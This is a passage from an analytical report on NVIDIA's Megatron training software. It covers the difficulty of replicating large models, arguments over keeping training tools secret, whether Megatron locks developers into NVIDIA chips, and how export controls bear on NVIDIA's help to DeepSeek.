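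AI21 had similar problems with Jurassic-1, whose larger version has 178 billion parameters. Lieber, Sharir and colleagues (2021) report in *Jurassic-1* that they built on both Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed. Working on more than 800 GPUs over many months, they still had to deal with numerical overflows, hardware failures and forms of parallelism beyond what such packages offered.

### New entrants in 2025 and 2026

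Software is less likely to be the main obstacle now. Newcomers can choose among several open training programs, and the K2 Team in Abu Dhabi replaced Megatron Core with its own. Training needs more compute than before because developers use far more text. The K2 Team's 2025 model has 70 billion parameters, less than half as many as GPT-3, but training it on 12 trillion tokens took about 16 times as much arithmetic. Apertus, a Swiss model, took more than five times as many GPU-hours as BigScience's BLOOM, and on faster chips.

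Expertise also still matters, since even the Apertus team relied on specialists from its supercomputing center and its suppliers. But these projects all succeeded. Groups that gave up for lack of chips or engineers rarely publish technical reports, so the recent evidence can't show which shortage stops more newcomers.

A group can avoid most of the expense of training by starting from a published model, as the Indian-language model's developers did using Megatron Bridge. NVIDIA's software made their work easier, but they saved more by not having to train the original model.

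### Should developers keep training tools secret?

Cottier argued in 2022 that labs could make it harder for others to catch up by protecting their training software and parallelism strategies as well as their models. He was concerned that if the technology spread quickly, it could bring forward very powerful AI and increase the number of developers competing to build it. Even when a lab keeps a model closed, others publish tools, datasets, smaller models and details of their methods, each of which makes the closed model easier to reproduce. Cottier called this a diffusion cascade and rated open-source tools as its most important driver, at five out of five.

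Cottier's example was GPT-3. OpenAI neither released nor explained its training software, and Cottier thought NVIDIA's engineers had to spend time filling that gap with Megatron-LM. This may have delayed some replications, but NVIDIA filled the gap within 11 months of the GPT-3 paper, and its tensor parallelism had been public since 2019. Withholding a lab's training code does little to slow replication if a chip supplier can write equivalent code and has its own reasons to publish it, so secrecy would have to include suppliers too. Cottier considered compute the most promising input to control, and the proposals in his summary concern datasets, algorithmic insights and security rather than training code.

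Secrecy would also affect some developers much more than others. Cottier found that Google and DeepMind already had the engineering skill to build a model like GPT-3 and had mainly lacked the insight that it would be so useful. Keeping the tools secret would have done little to slow them. Groups with compute but less experience, such as AI21 and BigScience, were the most likely to lose time.

Unlike OpenAI, BigScience published its fork, and Hugging Face described the failed run and the fixes that followed. Meta released metaseq and a logbook of its problems with OPT-175B. The argument for such openness is that papers often omit this knowledge, so every later team has to use its own GPU-hours to rediscover it. Lieber and colleagues, for example, listed their engineering problems in a footnote but left out the solutions as beyond the paper's scope.

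Black and colleagues at EleutherAI defended the release of a trained model, which people can use with a few GPUs. They argued that outside researchers need access to large models to study their safety, and that the companies and governments able to train such models are far more likely to do large-scale harm than a random individual. Training code is less dangerous to publish because it is of little use without a large cluster, but this also makes it less helpful to researchers who have no compute.

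## Whether wide use tied model builders to NVIDIA's chips

NVIDIA gives Megatron away and makes its money from the chips the code runs on. This could lead to lock-in, where customers stay with a supplier because switching would cost too much, even if a rival has a better product. If Megatron caused lock-in, moving the code to other chips should be hard, and developers who stop using Megatron should find it easier to switch away from NVIDIA's chips.

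### Why NVIDIA publishes the code

Training code for a large model has to suit the chip, so developers with working code for one chip have a reason to keep buying that chip. Shevlane thinks this helps explain why Google gave free TPU time to people replicating GPT-2. Anyone who built on their work would find it easier to stay on TPUs than to rewrite the code for NVIDIA's GPUs. Gokaslan, who had used the free TPUs, told him that GPT-2 was "really good marketing" for them.

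An OpenAI employee whom Shevlane calls Robin similarly said that NVIDIA gains when people can easily train large models on the machines it sells, but gains less from releasing trained models. As this would suggest, NVIDIA published the Megatron code in 2019 and withheld the model, although another OpenAI interviewee thought it held the model back to avoid bad publicity. NVIDIA's head of research placed AI research on the "demand" side of his organization, which tries to increase sales by developing "software systems and techniques that need GPUs to run well".

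This is good evidence of NVIDIA's motive, but not of Megatron's effect on developers. At first, Megatron probably gave them more choice, since it made GPUs a convenient alternative to TPUs for training models like GPT-2.

### The parts that depend on NVIDIA's hardware

Most of Megatron is Python code that calls PyTorch, which also runs on other companies' chips. Splitting a matrix across several processors works on those chips too. The parts specific to NVIDIA mainly make training faster, and some are easier to replace than others.

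| Part | Function | Dependence on NVIDIA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CUDA kernels | Carry out operations on the GPU | Need translation or rewriting for other chips |
| CUDA Graphs | Record a series of GPU operations and launch them together | NVIDIA's feature, though AMD has an equivalent |
| NCCL | Moves data between GPUs | NVIDIA's library, though AMD has a version with the same interface |
| FP8 formats | Store and multiply numbers in 8 bits | Some rival chips support 8-bit formats too, but need their own kernels |
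| NVFP4 | Stores and multiplies numbers in 4 bits | NVIDIA's own format |
| DeepEP and HybridEP | Send tokens to their experts and back | Tuned to NVIDIA's links between GPUs |

NVFP4 stores each number in 4 bits and adds an 8-bit scale for every 16 numbers, so each number takes an average of 4.5 bits, compared with 16 in BF16. This reduces memory use and communication, but a developer who relies on NVFP4 would have to change both the number format and the kernels to move to a chip that doesn't support it.

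These details matter more for mixture-of-experts models. NVIDIA found that matrix multiplications take about 70% of training time for Llama 3 405B, a dense model, but less than half for DeepSeek-V3. Much of the rest goes to smaller operations, whose speed depends heavily on how well their kernels are tuned and how quickly the program can launch them.

Communication also depends on the hardware. By NVIDIA's formula, each GPU sends about TKh(E − 1)/E numbers when it distributes its tokens. Here T is the number of tokens on the GPU, K is the number of experts per token, h is the length of the vector that represents a token, and E is the number of GPUs sharing the experts. In DeepSeek-V3, K is 8 and h is 7,168, so with 4,096 tokens per GPU and experts spread over 64 GPUs, each GPU sends about 231 million numbers, or 462 MB at two bytes each.

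NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs, carries 900 GB per second in each direction on Blackwell chips and could move this data in about half a millisecond. A typical network link, at 50 GB per second, would take about nine milliseconds. The model makes this exchange twice in each of its 58 expert layers, so the forward pass alone would need about 0.06 seconds of communication over NVLink and 1.1 seconds over the network. Good software hides some of this delay and keeps some of the traffic off the slow links. But a layout that works well in NVIDIA's NVL72 racks, which connect 72 GPUs by NVLink, may be slow on other machines.

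In March 2026, NVIDIA reported that Megatron Core trained DeepSeek-V3 at 1,233 trillion operations per second (TFLOPS) on each GB300 and 1,048 on each GB200, two of its Blackwell-generation chips. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B trained at 974 TFLOPS on each GB300 and 919 on each GB200. On the previous generation's H100, NVIDIA's largest benchmark, a dense model, reached 47% of the chip's theoretical 16-bit peak of about 989 TFLOPS, or about 465. A GB200's 16-bit peak is about two and a half times an H100's, so the new chip could account for the whole difference between 465 and 1,048.

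Megatron's users get code that NVIDIA has already tuned for its latest chips. Engineers who port the code to a rival chip have to repeat much of that tuning, and may have to do so again when NVIDIA updates the library.

### Ports to AMD, Intel and Huawei chips

Megatron's license lets NVIDIA's competitors adapt the code, and several have done so. AMD maintains a fork for its own GPUs. Intel has published Megatron-based examples for its Gaudi chips, and Argonne National Laboratory adapted Megatron-DeepSpeed for Aurora, a supercomputer with Intel GPUs. At startup, Huawei's MindSpeed library replaces parts of Megatron with versions for its Ascend chips.

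Developers have trained at least one large model this way. The Finnish company Silo AI and the University of Turku trained Poro 34B, a Finnish and English model with 34 billion parameters, using a fork of Megatron-DeepSpeed. They ran it on 512 of AMD's MI250X GPUs in LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland. Training on a trillion tokens took about two-thirds as much arithmetic as training GPT-3. AMD bought Silo AI in 2024, after the project had started.

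Engineers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured the efficiency of a similar port in *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (2023). Running Megatron-DeepSpeed on MI250X GPUs, they reached 36% of the chips' theoretical peak for a 175-billion-parameter model and 32% for a trillion-parameter one. NVIDIA's engineers had reached 52% with a trillion-parameter model on A100s in 2021. The gap reflects differences in chips, networks and tuning as well as any efficiency lost in porting. The Oak Ridge team didn't train its models to completion.

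The existence of a port is weak evidence of its quality. In June 2024, AMD hosted a copy of Microsoft's Megatron-DeepSpeed whose installation instructions still required CUDA, NCCL and APEX, an NVIDIA extension for PyTorch. A model builder would need working kernels, current instructions and test results on the rival chip before relying on such a copy.

These ports are evidence against strong lock-in. Megatron even helps NVIDIA's competitors, because their engineers don't have to design the parallelism themselves, and their customers can keep much of their existing code.

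### Leaving Megatron without leaving NVIDIA

Developers can also replace Megatron. On October 1, 2026, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released Olmo-core 3, its open training program for mixture-of-experts models (Wiggers 2026, *Introducing Olmo-core 3*). Its developers had tried a simple mixture-of-experts setup in Megatron-LM and found it slow. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues 2026), they used an earlier configuration, so the result does not show how fast the current Megatron Core is.

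Ai2's own older code was slow too. It used FSDP, which in Ai2's setup gathered the weights of all the experts for every small batch, even though each token used only a few. The new version combines expert parallelism with pipeline parallelism and a distributed optimizer, as Megatron Core does. Tao and colleagues tested it on models of 12.9 billion to 1.2 trillion parameters, using up to 512 of NVIDIA's B300 GPUs. The largest ran at 858 TFLOPS per GPU. NVIDIA's tests used different models and machines, so this result isn't evidence that Olmo-core is slower than Megatron Core.

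Olmo-core 3 is independent of Megatron but still relies on NVIDIA's software and chips. It sends tokens within a server using NVSHMEM, an NVIDIA library that lets one GPU write directly into another's memory. Its 8-bit kernels use special matrix instructions on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. A developer who switches from Megatron to Olmo-core would still have to replace much of the NVIDIA-specific code before moving to an AMD chip.

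TorchTitan is another alternative. *TorchTitan Update* (Simpson, 2026) calls it a "clean-room implementation", meaning that its developers wrote it without copying other code. By October 2026 it supported recent designs such as DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, and let users swap hardware-specific kernels without maintaining a fork of the model code. The swappable kernels should make it easier to support other chips, but the team ran its published reinforcement-learning tests on 20 and 40 NVIDIA GB300s.

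The EUROPA consortium, formed by the company Domyn and two German Fraunhofer institutes, used TorchTitan to train a model with about 952 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active per token. The training ran on JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Germany (Simpson, 2026, *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan*). One copy of the model took up 384 GH200s, and the engineers raised the speed from 90 to about 1,300 tokens per second on each. That is roughly 256 TFLOPS per chip, or a quarter of its 16-bit peak, not counting the extra work that attention requires for long texts.

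At that speed, one copy would process a trillion tokens in about 23 days. These were scaling experiments, not a finished training run. The consortium chose TorchTitan because it was flexible enough for detailed changes, some of which took advantage of NVIDIA's hardware. For example, the engineers saved space on the GPU by moving activations into the CPU's memory, because the GH200's link between its GPU and CPU is 36 times as fast as each GPU's connection to other servers.

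Megatron can't explain why Marin, an open project, trained its largest model on NVIDIA's chips, because Marin uses Google's JAX framework instead of PyTorch. Marin had already trained a 129-billion-parameter model on Google's TPUs (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*). For its next big model, with 535 billion parameters, it used an NVIDIA NVL72 cluster. Training ran at 21.5% of the theoretical peak speed (Wojdyla, 2026, *Expert parallelism at hero scale*), and the team finished pretraining on 18 trillion tokens on November 5, 2026 (Dial, 2026, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*).

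Google's engineers have moved a model in the other direction, from GPUs to TPUs. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes how they retrained Ai2's 7-billion-parameter model with MaxText, Google's JAX-based program. Ai2 had used PyTorch. The new run closely matched the original's training loss over about 5.9 trillion tokens and reached 44.5% of the theoretical peak performance of Google's Ironwood TPUs.

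The move took careful testing. A bug in the data loader made the new model look better than the original, until tests on unseen text showed that it had memorized some of its training data. The engineers also found that the design suited GPUs better than TPUs. When they changed the attention block from 32 heads of size 128 to 16 heads of size 256, an Ironwood TPU ran the model 12.4% faster with the same number of parameters and operations. A model's design can therefore tie developers to a type of chip, whatever training program they use.

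In many public projects, the choice of chip came before the choice of software. BigScience and the Swiss developers of Apertus used Megatron on public supercomputers that already had NVIDIA GPUs. EUROPA also had NVIDIA chips but used TorchTitan. Poro's developers had AMD chips, so they adapted Megatron to them. Software may still influence which chips a supercomputing center buys, since the center wants chips that can run its users' programs. But Megatron is only one of many programs that depend on CUDA, so its own influence is probably small.

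### NVIDIA's help to DeepSeek

US export controls limit which AI chips NVIDIA can sell in China, but better software for the permitted chips could partly offset the controls. In a letter of January 28, 2026, published by the House Select Committee on China (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that NVIDIA had given DeepSeek extensive technical support. Moolenaar, who relied on NVIDIA's own documents, wrote that the company's staff helped DeepSeek train much more efficiently, which allowed it to get nearly leading performance from H800 chips.

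NVIDIA designed the H800 for the Chinese market and sold it there until the US government restricted it in 2023. The documents cover NVIDIA's work in 2024, according to a Reuters report on the letter carried by The Standard. Moolenaar acknowledged that DeepSeek appeared to be an ordinary civilian company at the time and that NVIDIA treated it as a legitimate customer. He did not accuse NVIDIA of breaking export law. He was mainly concerned that the Chinese military later used DeepSeek's models.

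NVIDIA replied that China has more than enough domestic chips for all its military needs, and that it would make no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology. The reply addresses military use, but not the claim that NVIDIA's engineers made DeepSeek's training more efficient.

The letter is about direct help from NVIDIA's staff and doesn't mention Megatron. Moolenaar quotes a phrase about the "co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware", but doesn't name a framework. The "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report", published in December 2024, says the model was trained with HAI-LLM, a framework DeepSeek's engineers built from scratch. The case is therefore not evidence that Megatron helped DeepSeek get around the controls.

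The same report also weakens part of Moolenaar's evidence. Both the phrase about co-design and the statement he quotes that V3 needed only 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours appear in it, where DeepSeek's engineers were describing their own work. NVIDIA's staff may still have given valuable help, but these quotations don't show it.

### Export rules and published software

The US Export Administration Regulations, which cover most commercial technology, generally don't apply to published software. Software counts as published if anyone can get it and pass it on without restriction. Megatron is on GitHub under a license that allows this, so a Chinese company can normally download it without NVIDIA needing an export license.

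The rules make exceptions for some encryption software and for certain files that 3D printers can use to make guns. The government could try to add one for training code, but thousands of people have already copied Megatron. In January 2025 the Commerce Department wrote controls on the weights of the most advanced AI models, but exempted published weights. In May it announced that it would withdraw the whole rule.

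Private technical help has no such general exemption. Whether it requires a license depends on the technology, the recipient and the intended use. Regulators could therefore restrict the kind of help Moolenaar described without restricting published code.

Chip controls can limit how many GPUs a developer has, but efficient software lets the developer do more with them. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion active parameters, which takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Over 2.788 million GPU-hours, that averages about 330 TFLOPS per GPU, a third of the H800's 16-bit peak. At half that speed, DeepSeek would have needed twice as many chips or twice as much time.

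Restricting American code would also be less effective because Chinese developers publish their own. DeepSeek released its DeepEP communication library in 2025, and both Megatron Core and Olmo-core now support it. Dependence on NVIDIA-specific code can strengthen chip controls, because developers who lose access to NVIDIA's chips must do more work to switch to Huawei's, although Huawei's adaptation of Megatron reduces that work.
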